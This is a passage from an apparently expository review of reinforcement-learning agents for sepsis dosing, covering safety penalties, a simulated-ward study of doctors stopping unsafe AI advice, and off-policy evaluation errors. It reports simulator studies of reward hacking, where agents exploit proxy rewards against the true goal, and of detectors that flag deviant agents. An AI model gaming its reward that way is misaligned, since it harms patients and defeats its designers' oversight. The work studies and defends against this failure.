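If the team used the loss exactly as the equation gives it, the new penalty would have had almost no effect on what the network learned. Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Suppose a patient was on no vasopressor, and the network estimates the value of the top dose at 9.1 and of a moderate dose at 9.0. The agent recommends the top dose, and the penalty is 0.036λ₂. If a small adjustment lowers the top dose's estimate to 9.09, the agent still recommends that dose and the penalty stays the same. The penalty disappears only when the estimate falls below 9.0. Until then, the penalty's gradient is zero, and increasing λ₂ doesn't change that.

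The program may not have followed the equation exactly. Jia and colleagues write that the new term penalises "the output Q-values" when the dose changes too much. A program that multiplied the excess change by the Q-value of the recommended treatment, for example, would have a usable gradient. The team also tuned the agent's settings by hand. If they preferred settings with a lower total loss, the penalty could have helped them select an agent with fewer jumps without training the network to avoid them.

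Researchers can separate the effects of two changes with an ablation, an experiment that removes one change at a time. Here, an ablation would need four agents: one with neither change, one with only the new feature, one with only the penalty, and one with both. Neither of the two York papers reports such a test, nor does Jia's thesis.

Some indirect evidence for the feature comes from Lu and colleagues, who found that removing treatment history from an agent's input made it recommend vasopressors far more often. Giving an agent more information about past doses might have the opposite effect, which would fit the fall from 38% to 24% in the York study. But the York agent already had some information about the drugs each patient had received, so the two experiments are not equivalent.

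Chance may also have contributed to the large fall from 756 patients to 170. Lu and colleagues had shown how much the random seed alone can change an agent's doses, but Jia and colleagues report one result for each version of their agent. Without repeated training runs, nobody can tell how much of the fall would recur.

### Patients who received the doctors' doses

The York test used patients whom doctors had already treated, so the readings the agent received in each window resulted from the doctors' doses, not its own. Suppose a patient has low blood pressure and is on no vasopressor. The agent recommends a dose of 0.786, but the doctor gives 0.04. In the next window, the agent receives readings from a patient on 0.04 whose pressure has risen a little. If the doctor had followed the agent's advice, the patient would have been on 0.786, perhaps with very high pressure, and the agent might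 have recommended stopping the drug at once.

The count of jumps therefore measures how the agent responds to patients whose treatment was chosen by doctors. It could be too low if the agent tends to overshoot and then reverse, or too high if it would have kept its first dose steady. The new feature adds to this uncertainty because, in the records, it reflects changes the doctors made.

To estimate the agents' values, Jia's team used the fitted model to predict the next state when an agent chose a different treatment from the doctor. They could also have counted dose changes along these simulated courses of treatment. This count would have depended on the model's accuracy, but a large difference from the original count would have been a useful warning.

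### Four scenarios in the AI Clinician's reward

In the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Festor and Komorowski explain that Jia had identified the AI Clinician's lack of hard-coded rules against obviously dangerous decisions as a hazard. They compared such decisions to a self-driving car reversing into a wall. The clinicians on the team then defined four of them, covering extreme underdosing and overdosing of both drugs, and penalised them in the reward rather than prohibiting them.

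The definitions in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* use mean arterial pressure and, in two scenarios, central venous pressure, a rough guide to how full the circulation is. Both are in mm Hg. The dataset had 984,269 decision points:

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Doctors' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
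| B | Arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 mcg/kg/min | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | Arterial pressure at most 55 and central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
| D | Arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

The team subtracted 30 points from the reward wherever a doctor's recorded decision met one of these definitions. They kept the reward for 90-day survival and retrained the agent by Q-learning. They found the value of 30 by trial and error and reported that it was necessary and sufficient to change the agent's policy.

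Doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions in total. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 and the modified version 18,929, or 12% fewer than the doctors. More than half of this improvement came from the original agent, which had no penalties. The penalties removed another 1,150 unsafe choices, about 6% of the original agent's total. The doctors' figures in the table add up to 22,489 rather than 21,489. The difference of exactly 1,000 suggests a misprint, although some decisions may fit two scenarios.

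Before retraining, the team also compared the original agent with the doctors over a range of blood pressure limits. The agent made significantly fewer unsafe decisions in every scenario except C. However, the statistical test treats decisions as independent, although a patient whose pressure stays low for ten hours contributes several similar ones. The test therefore overstates the certainty of these differences.

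### How much survival offsets a 30-point penalty

With the AI Clinician's rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and p as the probability of survival, the expected reward without discounting is:

$$100p - 100(1-p) = 200p - 100$$

Each percentage point of survival is therefore worth 2 points, so a single 30-point penalty offsets a gain of 15 percentage points. If the agent estimates that a patient has a 76% chance of survival with an unsafe treatment and 60% with the best safe one, it still chooses the unsafe treatment, because the advantage of 16 percentage points is worth 32 points, which is more than the penalty.

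Discounting makes the penalty slightly stronger, because the penalty is immediate and survival comes later. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten windows left, the unsafe treatment must improve survival by about 16.6 percentage points to offset the penalty. Penalties also add up, so four unsafe decisions in one stay subtract 120 reward points, equivalent to 60 percentage points of survival.

Few unsafe treatments would have an advantage of 15 points if the estimates were accurate, but the agent may estimate a treatment's value from very few patients. If doctors gave an unsafe treatment to five patients in the same clinical state and all five survived, its estimated survival would be 100%. Against a common treatment with 80% survival, that apparent advantage is worth 40 points, so the agent would recommend the unsafe treatment despite the penalty.

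The same penalty also applies to all four scenarios, although their dangers differ. The team note that designers can adjust the penalty for each scenario, but give no clinical reason for valuing any scenario at 15 percentage points of survival.

### Why most unsafe choices remained

The AI Clinician's coarse patient states may have weakened the penalties considerably. The original agent grouped patients into 750 states and made the same recommendation for everyone in a state. The team describes changes to the reward and the learning method but mentions none to the states. If they kept the same grouping, the penalty on a treatment was averaged over patients with different blood pressures.

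Suppose a state contains 1,000 recorded decisions to give no treatment, and the patient's arterial pressure was below 55 in 100 of them. Only those 100 decisions receive the penalty, so the value of giving no treatment falls by an average of 3 points. An estimated survival advantage of 1.5 percentage points is enough to offset that. The agent then recommends no treatment for every patient in the state, including those whose pressure is below 55, for whom the recommendation counts as unsafe.

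A larger penalty would not fully solve this problem. At 300 points, the average in this example would be 30, and the agent would probably recommend treatment for everyone in the state, including the patients in the other 900 cases, who may not need it. Such cases can also be spread thinly across states. In Scenario C, the data include only 661 patients' decision points, fewer than one per state on average. A rule that checks each patient's measurements would avoid this problem.

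Confounding probably also favoured some unsafe decisions. The patients doctors had left untreated in scenario A had lower SOFA scores, lower lactate and less sedation. The doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Such patients are more likely to survive with or without treatment, so their records raise the estimated value of withholding it.

For the same reason, the right number of "unsafe" decisions is above zero. The team acknowledge that doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high in a patient with a brain haemorrhage, which can count as unsafe in scenario B. Some patients near the end of life probably also remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. Their doctors may have deliberately left low blood pressure untreated, and the agent could have learned from these cases.

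The modified agent recommended low doses of vasopressor more often than the original. The team thought these doses might be a response to untreated low blood pressure. But scenario A applies only when a patient receives no vasopressor, so even a tiny dose avoids the penalty. For a patient with a pressure of 50, a dose of 0.04 might be a sensible start or far too little, and the agent's reward does not distinguish between the two until the patient survives or dies.

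### Policy values of 99.5 and 90

The team estimated a median value of 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the modified one and 0 for the doctors. They concluded that the penalties had made the agent safer without substantially reducing its performance, and that the usual trade-off was "not really apparent here".

These values are hard to believe as estimates of survival. Without discounting, a value of 99.5 means that 99.75% of patients survive, and a value of 0 means that half of the doctors' patients die. In the records used for the original AI Clinician, 22.5% of patients died, which gives a value of 55. Discounting makes 99.5 even less plausible, because with the original factor of 0.99, certain survival has a value of only 99 when the outcome is one window away, and less when it is further off.

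The uncertainty range for the original agent is also suspicious. Across 2,000 resamples of the data, the middle half of the estimates were all 99.5. This could again be because there were only a few matching patients, nearly all of whom survived.

The drop from 99.5 to 90 has no clear meaning either. The team point out that the new reward includes penalties, so a lower value is expected even if survival does not change. The 9.5-point difference could mean one penalty for roughly every three patients, a fall in survival of almost 5 percentage points, or a mixture. Reporting survival and penalties separately would have shown which. The combined values do not show that the penalties had little effect on survival.

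### Penalties in the loss and in the reward

Where designers put a penalty affects what the agent can learn from it. A penalty in the reward also lowers the value of earlier windows, so the agent can learn to avoid situations in which every good option is unsafe, for example by giving less fluid before a patient becomes overloaded. The York penalty, by contrast, applies only to the current recommendation and leaves the reward in the target unchanged.

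The York design has an advantage when doctors rarely make the dangerous choice, because it calculates the penalty from the agent's own recommendation and needs no recorded examples of that choice. The penalties in the AI Clinician's reward came from decisions that doctors had made. That works for untreated low blood pressure, with more than 15,000 examples, but doctors made very large dose jumps in only about 3% of the York test patients. A network trained with a reward penalty on jumps would have to generalise from those few cases.

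A reward penalty is easier to interpret than a loss penalty. Clinicians can discuss whether an unsafe decision should count as much as 15 percentage points of survival, but λ₂, the weight on the loss penalty, has no such clinical meaning. But a loss penalty makes agents easier to compare because it leaves the reward function unchanged. The York team used the same reward function to evaluate all three policies, while the two versions of the AI Clinician had different reward functions.

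The two repairs also address different dangers. None of the four scenarios penalises a jump from no vasopressor to the top dose in a patient with an arterial pressure of 70. The York loss does not penalise leaving a patient untreated at a pressure of 50, and its dose-change term discourages a large first dose even in an emergency. Designers could combine the penalties, but they would have to decide when a rapid dose increase is justified.

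Both penalties use only information available when the agent recommends a dose. Designers could therefore check the proposed dose against the patient's readings and current dose, and block it if it is unsafe. This hard limit would not depend on the agent learning to avoid unsafe doses.

Later researchers changed the objective in other ways. Yan and Shen (2025) use a constraint cost based on medical knowledge of safe physiological limits. Tu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use Conservative Q-Learning, which deliberately underestimates the value of treatments that are rare in the data. They also reward changes in APACHE II, a score of how severely ill an intensive-care patient is.

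Conservative Q-Learning could discourage sudden jumps even if no one lists them as a danger, because doctors seldom make them. It offers less protection against dangerous decisions that are common. Doctors withheld treatment in more than half of the cases in scenario A, so an agent that avoids only rare decisions would be unlikely to avoid withholding treatment.

### How often doctors stopped unsafe advice

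Doctors may catch some of the unsafe recommendations that remain after training. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine, saw advice on a screen and chose again. The doctors then said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the advice.

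The researchers had written the advice themselves, although they told the doctors that it came from an AI system validated on past data. It was safe for four patients and unsafe for two, and the first patient always came with safe advice to establish some trust. An earlier version of the study by Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, lists the doses. In the table below, arterial pressure is an estimate from each patient's blood pressure reading, and advice gives fluid in mL an hour followed by norepinephrine in mcg/kg/min:

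| Patient | Arterial pressure | Norepinephrine at the start | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 50, pneumonia | 54 | None | 900; 0 | 40; 0 |
| Woman, 84, urinary infection | 61 | None | 70; 0.09 | 5; 0.75 |
| Woman, 42, new infection in intensive care | 69 | Low dose | 50; 0.04 | 100; 0.54 |
| Man, 63, perforated colon | 80 | 0.34 | 236; 0.38 | 20; 0 |
| Woman, 33, infected heart valves | 60 | 0.04 | 30; 0.02 | 278; 0.47 |
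| Man, 29, severe soft-tissue infection | 65 | 0.14 | 0; 0.19 | 377; 0.02 |

None of the six unsafe recommendations would have triggered a penalty in the modified AI Clinician. The first comes closest to scenario A, because the patient's blood pressure is below 55 and he would get no vasopressor, but he would get 40 mL of fluid an hour and the scenario's limit is 20. The York penalty would apply only to the second, which jumps from no vasopressor to the top dose level. Clinical experts on the research team considered all six dangerous, so penalties that cover a few precisely defined cases can miss many other dangerous ones.

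The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior or second opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that a second doctor would probably have rejected the recommendation, but they did not test this. Doctors asked for help in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation, so many of these requests were not a response to the unsafe recommendation.

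Unsafe advice was much more common in the study than it would be from the modified AI Clinician, which made an unsafe choice at 1.9% of decision points. If doctors responded to its advice as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 16 of the 19 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000 and 284 of the 981 safe ones, so about 95% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Doctors who rarely encounter unsafe advice might also become less alert to it.

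The advice also influenced the doctors' own prescriptions, so a doctor can reject a dangerous recommendation and still move partway towards it. The doctors changed at least one dose in 46% of cases. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Festor and colleagues attribute such differences to the extreme doses in the unsafe advice.

The screen also explained each recommendation, for example by listing the patient data that had most influenced it. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the doctors, showed that these doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but did not look more often at the explanations. They also did not look more at the patient's chart or monitor, where they might have found the reason for the problem. These results are evidence against relying on explanations to expose dangerous advice.

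In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse tried three times to change the doctor's decision. If the doctor had rejected the AI's advice, the nurse suggested that the AI had seen thousands more patients than the doctor had, and asked what would happen if the family learned that the doctor had gone against it. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds and accepted the unsafe advice.

Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on extreme doses could make doctors seem better at stopping unsafe advice than they would be in practice. The doctors were also under no time pressure and made only one decision per patient, whereas an agent on a real ward would give new advice every few hours. The study therefore did not test whether doctors would notice a dangerous change between consecutive recommendations.

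## Tests in simulators where the true objective is known, 2022–2025

Nobody could tell from hospital records whether the penalties that Festor's team added to the AI Clinician's reward would have left patients worse off. Tests of any reward function on such records have this problem. To show directly that a reward is misspecified, researchers need outcomes for patients whom the agent treated from start to finish, and the records contain no such patients. A poor off-policy estimate might be due to the reward, the data or the method of estimation.

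In a simulator, researchers can define two reward functions, a proxy and a "true" objective. They train an agent on the proxy alone, let it treat simulated patients, and score the results on the true objective. They can also train a second agent on the true objective. If the second agent does well and the first does badly, with everything else the same, the reward caused the difference.

Without a simulator, researchers have to infer much more. *medR* (2026), which presents a method for designing clinical rewards, reports that agents with simple intermediate rewards learned to keep patients stable without helping them recover, because stability earned a bonus. The evidence comes from estimates based on hospital records, in which the agents did well on survival but poorly on another measure, and had low estimated value for decisions about ventilation and dialysis. The explanation is plausible,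 but nobody observed such an agent treating a patient.

### Insulin doses and pandemic restrictions

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested nine proxy rewards in four simulators, which covered road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and a video game.

The glucose task involves a patient with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), and too little causes it to rise. Every five minutes, the agent receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chooses the next dose.

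The proxy was a medical measure of the risk of a hypoglycaemic episode. The true objective was the expected cost to a patient with little money, at $1,350 for each emergency visit and $0.32 for each unit of insulin. Larger agents reduced the risk more than smaller ones did, but they used so much more insulin that the total cost rose. One emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger agents must have used more than that much extra insulin for each visit they prevented. Many doctors would still prefer the larger agents because they lowered the patient's health risk.

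The pandemic simulator uses data from Austin, Texas, to model a population. Each day the agent receives test results and can tighten, relax or keep the restrictions, which have five stages. The true objective combines health, economic and political costs. When a proxy gave too little weight to health, larger agents did not have lower true scores. With another proxy, which left out political cost, the true score fell sharply as agents got larger. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives the coefficients for its version of this second proxy: 10 for infections, 0.1 for less severe restrictions and 0.01 for smooth changes. The missing political term has a coefficient of 10, the same as for infections.

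The larger pandemic agents tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They did well on health and the economy, and lost points only because the true objective includes a political penalty for restrictions imposed when the public sees few signs of illness.

The results for all nine proxies, grouped by the three kinds of misspecification, were:

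| Error in the proxy | Proxies tested | True score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Different quantity for the same concept | 4 | 3 |
| Too narrow a scope | 1 | 1 |

Pan and his co-authors invented these nine proxies, so the table does not show how often each kind of error causes harm in practice.

### More capable agents, lower true scores

Pan and colleagues measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. For four of the five harmful proxies, the true score dropped suddenly at a certain size, as the agent switched to a different strategy. In the traffic simulator, for example, small agents merged onto a motorway by slightly slowing the other cars. Larger ones stopped on the slip road and never merged, which raised the average speed but left the cars behind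 them stuck. The glucose agents showed no sudden change.

Three other kinds of capability had similar effects, although the evidence for each comes from a single simulator. In the video game, longer training first raised both the proxy and true scores, then lowered the true score. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration left the proxy score about the same and lowered the true score. In the pandemic simulator, more testing gave the agent better information, but its true score fell slightly. The equivalents for a sepsis agent would be longer training, more dose levels and more frequent measurements, which designers would normally consider improvements.

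More capable agents did no worse on the true objective when the proxy was good enough. One proxy in the video game rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger agents trained on it also scored more points in the game itself.

Checking whether a proxy correlates with the real goal can fail to reveal that the proxy is bad. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 runs of each agent and found that it was usually strongly positive, even where the true score fell. It was lower at the end of training than near the start, but still high.

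The study also tested three detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. In the pandemic simulator, 6 of the 13 agents were problematic. Two detectors used the average difference in behaviour, and they rated a problematic agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one 45% and 60% of the time (guessing would achieve 50%). The third used the range of the differences over time and achieved 88%. Averages can hide short, extreme departures from normal practice, such as a single jump in vasopressor dose. But the third detector did worse than the other two on some of the traffic tasks, and none of the three worked well on every task.

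### Reward hacking in symbols

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, which in a hospital could be the doctors' usual practice. Let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy. J(π, R) is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted, that policy π earns under R. The symbol μ_base stands for how often the base policy reaches each state and gives each treatment there. R̃ counts as a proxy for R if the two are positively correlated under the base policy:

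$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{base}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0$$

Each σ is a standard deviation, so r is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π that was optimised for R̃ earns less true reward than the base policy:

$$J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$$

The first condition excludes rewards that were never plausible proxies for recovery, such as a reward for patients' deaths, even though an agent trained on one would do great harm. Under the second condition, an agent that does slightly better than the doctors is not reward hacking, even if a better reward function would have saved many more patients. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a stricter test, under which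 a proxy is misspecified if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the best possible policy.

The correlation r depends only on what the base policy does. An agent in training searches for the highest proxy reward, which may come from treatments that doctors rarely or never give. For those treatments, the proxy and the true reward may be unrelated.

### A proxy that agrees with the goal at usual doses

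Suppose a patient has low blood pressure and needs a single decision about the vasopressor dose. The proxy gives points for raising the pressure. The true goal also subtracts points for harm from the drug, such as a disturbed heart rhythm. The doses are the medians from Jia and colleagues' grid, and the points are invented:

| Dose (mcg/kg/min) | Proxy | True goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 4 |
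| 0.135 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.27 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.786 | 14 | −10 |

If doctors use the first four doses equally often and never use the fifth, the proxy and true scores have a correlation of 0.99, and the doctors' average true score is 4.75. An agent that maximises the proxy chooses 0.786, which scores 14 on the proxy but has a true score of −10. This is reward hacking, despite the high correlation in the doctors' data.

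Now suppose doctors give the top dose 1% of the time and divide the rest equally among the other four. The correlation drops to 0.78, which many designers would find reassuring, but the agent still chooses the top dose.

### Staying close to the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the agent for departing from the base policy. The agent maximises:

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

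The chi-squared divergence, χ², is large when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does. The weight λ is smaller when the proxy correlates more strongly with the goal. They proved that any policy that scores higher than the base policy on this formula also earns more true reward, provided it never does anything the base policy never does. They also showed that such a policy may not exist.

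In the example where doctors give the top dose 1% of the time, λ is about 2.4. Always giving the top dose has a χ² of 99, so its score is 14 − 24.2, or −10.2. Always giving 0.27 has a χ² of about 3 and scores 10 − 4.2, or 5.8. The doctors' own mixture has no penalty and scores 5.6. The formula therefore ranks 0.27 slightly above the doctors' mixture and the top dose far below it, as does the true goal.

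For the glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles of the two rewards. The true objective was now the patient's health risk, and the proxy put the cost of treatment first. Their base policy imitated a conventional automatic insulin controller. The table gives the median true score over five training runs, where numbers closer to zero are better:

| Agent | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic |
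|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, with a χ² penalty on unusual actions | −74.8 | −12.29 |
| Proxy, with a χ² penalty on unusual states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| Trained on the true objective | −43.4 | −2.65 |

The glucose agent trained on the proxy alone gave too little insulin, and its score was about eight times as bad as the base policy's. If the proxy used the same costs as Pan and colleagues' study, it counted the costs of insulin and of emergency visits for low blood sugar, but not the damage from high blood sugar. Giving less insulin would lower both costs, which is a likely reason the agent gave too little.

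The penalty on unusual actions did not help, because each dose was only slightly lower than the base policy's. Over many five-minute steps, these small differences moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The penalty that also covered unusual states discouraged this drift. A doctor who checks one recommendation at a time could miss similar drift, and so could the York penalty on large dose changes.

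With the penalty on states and actions, the glucose agent closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and the agent trained on the true objective. In the pandemic simulator, the same penalty closed only 11% of the gap, and the best of the other penalties closed 21%. An agent that has to stay close to a mediocre policy may be unable to reach a much better one.

### Later tests on the same tasks

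Other researchers have since found the same failures in these simulators. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained agents on the cost-based glucose proxy, the agents again saved money but harmed the patient's health. Agents in the pandemic simulator kept severe restrictions in place even when infections were low.

They then repaired the proxies. A simulated judge used the true objective to choose between the agent's behaviour and a reference policy's, and the program learned a correction from those choices. Agents trained on the repaired rewards outperformed the reference policy in all four simulators. Repairing the rewards also worked better than keeping the agent close to the reference policy, which was often too poor to be a useful guide. But when they trained an agent for longer on the repaired glucose reward, its performance on the true objective eventually got worse. A reward that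 passes one round of testing may therefore fail after more training.

Liu and colleagues found a practical problem with Laidlaw and colleagues' results. The best penalty strength in each simulator was the one that gave the highest true score, which designers don't have outside a simulator. The choice of strength matters because only three of the seven that Laidlaw and colleagues tried for the glucose agent's penalty on states and actions gave a better result than the base policy.

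Liu and colleagues instead trained each agent against the least favourable true reward with a given correlation to the proxy. These agents had better worst-case scores than those trained by the earlier method, and competitive scores on the actual true objective. Designers still have to choose the correlation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to do so.

Not every error in a proxy reward leads to reward hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical study of agents that learn by adjusting their policy directly, separates harmful reward errors from helpful ones. It also describes a less obvious harm, in which a poor choice earns a middling proxy reward and the agent can get stuck near it during training. The agent then improves more slowly, even though the best choice still has the highest reward.

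### Who writes the true objective

Pan and colleagues' glucose agents did badly because they spent too much money protecting the patient's health, and Laidlaw and colleagues' agents did badly because they neglected health to save money. Both results depend on which of the two rewards the researchers called "true". Pan and colleagues are inconsistent about this, because their summary of the nine proxies gives the glucose task's objective as minimising health risk. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses two different "ground-truth" rewards for each of the glucose, pandemic and traffic tasks. These experiments show that an agent trained on one objective can do very badly on another, but doctors and patients still have to decide which objective is right.

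The simulators also differ from hospitals in how the agents learn. Laidlaw and colleagues trained each glucose agent for 500 rounds of 100,000 decisions, or about 475 years of treatment at one decision every five minutes. The agent could try unusual doses, observe the reward and repeat the doses that increased it. A sepsis agent that learns from records cannot experiment like this, so it may be less likely to discover a loophole in its reward. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that methods for learning from records might prevent reward hacking, but they did not test this.

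*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) notes that agents can exploit errors in a simulator as well as errors in a reward. Some of Pan and colleagues' video-game agents exploited a bug that stopped their plane at the start of a level, where it could survive without shooting. A treatment that works only because of an error in a patient simulator would be harder to recognise than this bug.

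None of these experiments involved fluids or vasopressors. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built a sepsis simulator from MIMIC-III records, using simplified equations for the body's responses and a neural network to correct them. Its reward is based on SOFA, with a penalty for vasopressor use, and the simulator tracks lactate separately as a measure of safety. Researchers could use it to check whether an agent that improves the SOFA-based score also keeps lactate low, although lactate is only a proxy for recovery. Testing sudden dose changes would be harder, because doctors rarely moved patients from no vasopressor straight to the top dose, and a simulator trained on their records would have little basis for predicting the effects.

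## Errors in data and timing compared with errors in the reward, 2024–2026

The simulator experiments varied only the reward. Sepsis agents also depend on how researchers prepare hospital records, including dividing each stay into time windows, averaging the measurements and matching them with treatments. Mistakes at this stage can lead to dangerous advice even when the reward is right. Several studies between 2024 and 2026 measured how much the preparation and the evaluation method matter.

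### Random doses that outscore trained agents

In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) compared ten policies on sepsis records from the Boston database. Four were trained agents: a deep Q-network (DQN) and three others (CQL, IQL and BCQ) whose methods keep them close to treatments found in the records. The fifth was a network that imitated the doctors. The other five ignored the patient's condition. One gave no drugs, one gave the maximum dose of both drugs, one alternated at random between those two extremes, one picked any of the 25 treatments with equal probability, and one picked treatments at random according to how often each occurred in the records.

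The team used three reward functions. The first gave +100 for survival in hospital and −100 for death. The second was Raghu and colleagues' formula based on SOFA and lactate. The third subtracted points in every window according to NEWS2 (National Early Warning Score 2), which is used to detect patients who are getting worse. The team ran 17,550 evaluations across nine performance measures, 13 patient groups and five random seeds.

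The table gives values estimated on the whole test set with weighted importance sampling, the method the AI Clinician's designers used. Higher values are better, and the columns use different scales.

| Policy | Survival reward | SOFA and lactate reward | NEWS2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 61.54 | 9.47 | −4.39 |
| No drugs | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |
| Maximum doses | −89.05 | −12.25 | −4.62 |
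| No drugs or maximum doses, at random | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |
| Random, equal chances | 86.80 | 16.26 | −3.84 |
| Random, weighted by frequency | 86.87 | 16.43 | −3.78 |
| Imitation of the doctors | 86.66 | 15.49 | −4.22 |
| DQN | 87.62 | 12.41 | −3.79 |
| CQL | 89.37 | 13.84 | −4.10 |
| IQL | 84.29 | 10.24 | −5.83 |
| BCQ | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |

With the SOFA and lactate reward, both random policies scored higher than all four trained agents. With the NEWS2 reward, the weighted random policy again came first. The trained agents did better with the survival reward, but the equal-chance random policy still scored higher than two of them and far higher than the doctors. The network that imitated the doctors scored 25 points higher than the doctors did, which makes little sense if the estimates are accurate.

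The weighted random policy may not work as described. According to the appendix, it has a 0.14% chance of choosing no drugs, which seems far too low for a policy meant to choose each option as often as doctors did. The equal-chance policy does not have this problem and did almost as well.

These scores depend heavily on a model of how likely the doctors were to choose each treatment. Luo and colleagues found that this model made its largest errors where it predicted a low probability, and those cases receive the most weight. The equal-chance policy gives every treatment a probability of 0.04. If the model estimates the probability of the doctors' choice in a window as 0.5, that window multiplies the patient's weight by 0.08, but if the estimate is 0.01, it multiplies the weight by 4. If the true probability in the second case was 0.05, the factor should have been 0.8, so the error in that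 single window gives the patient five times the correct weight.

Some estimates in the table also appear to depend on a single patient. The value 84.29 is 100 × 0.99¹⁷, the discounted reward for one survivor with a full record of 18 windows. The no-drug policy, the policy that alternates between extremes, and BCQ all have this value, and they also tie under the other two rewards. The most likely explanation is that one survivor who received no drugs for three days outweighed all the other patients in the calculation.

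A second type of estimator, which combines these weights with a model's predictions, gave quite different results. With the NEWS2 reward, it rated all ten policies above the doctors and ranked the maximum-dose policy second. With the survival reward, it gave every policy a value between −0.95 and −0.35, although the doctors' actual average was 61.54.

### What it would take to show that one reward is safer

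An estimate of this kind cannot support a claim that one reward is safer than another, or that random doses are good for patients. Scores under different rewards are on different scales, and even on one scale the ranking can depend on the estimator and a handful of patients. Luo and colleagues also found that the reward affects the quality of the evaluation. The models that predicted returns made large errors with the final reward of ±100 or ±15, but not with the smoother NEWS2 reward, so a reward can look better because its returns are easier to predict.

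A convincing comparison would train the same type of agent on the same records with each reward, repeat the training with several seeds, and judge the results on an outcome that neither reward includes. It would also test random and no-drug policies. If these score better than the doctors, the evaluation has failed and its ranking of the trained agents means little. To assess safety, researchers would also need to count specific dangers, such as untreated low blood pressure or sudden dose changes, which Luo's team did not do.

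Their results do show that the reward changes what an agent recommends. They measured the typical gap between each policy's vasopressor dose and the doctors' dose. For the DQN agent, the gap was 0.32 micrograms per kilogram per minute with either the survival reward or the SOFA and lactate reward, the same as for a policy of giving no drugs. With the NEWS2 reward, it rose to 0.44. The records and the algorithm had not changed, so the reward caused the difference. However, a larger gap is not necessarily more dangerous, because the doctors' doses are not always best. Each agent was also a single-layer network, and more complex agents might respond differently.

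### A treatment paired with its own effects

Timing errors can arise when researchers match treatments with patient states. If they use the average blood pressure over a time window as the patient's state when the doctor chose the dose for that window, the average already includes some of the drug's effects. In real use, the agent must recommend a dose before it has had any effect.

Suppose 200 similar patients have an arterial pressure of 50 at the start of a window. Doctors give a vasopressor to 100 of them. In 80 of these patients the pressure rises to 75 after an hour, so the average for the window is about 69. In the other 20 it stays at 50, as it does in the 100 untreated patients. The numbers of survivors are invented:

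| Group | Patients | Survivors | Average pressure in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor, pressure recovers | 80 | 72 | 69 |
| Vasopressor, pressure stays low | 20 | 8 | 50 |
| No vasopressor | 100 | 60 | 50 |

The drug raises survival from 60% to 80%. But in the mismatched records, the only treated patients with a pressure of 50 are the 20 who did not respond. Of these, 40% survive, compared with 60% of untreated patients at the same recorded pressure. An agent that maximises survival would therefore withhold the drug from patients with low blood pressure.

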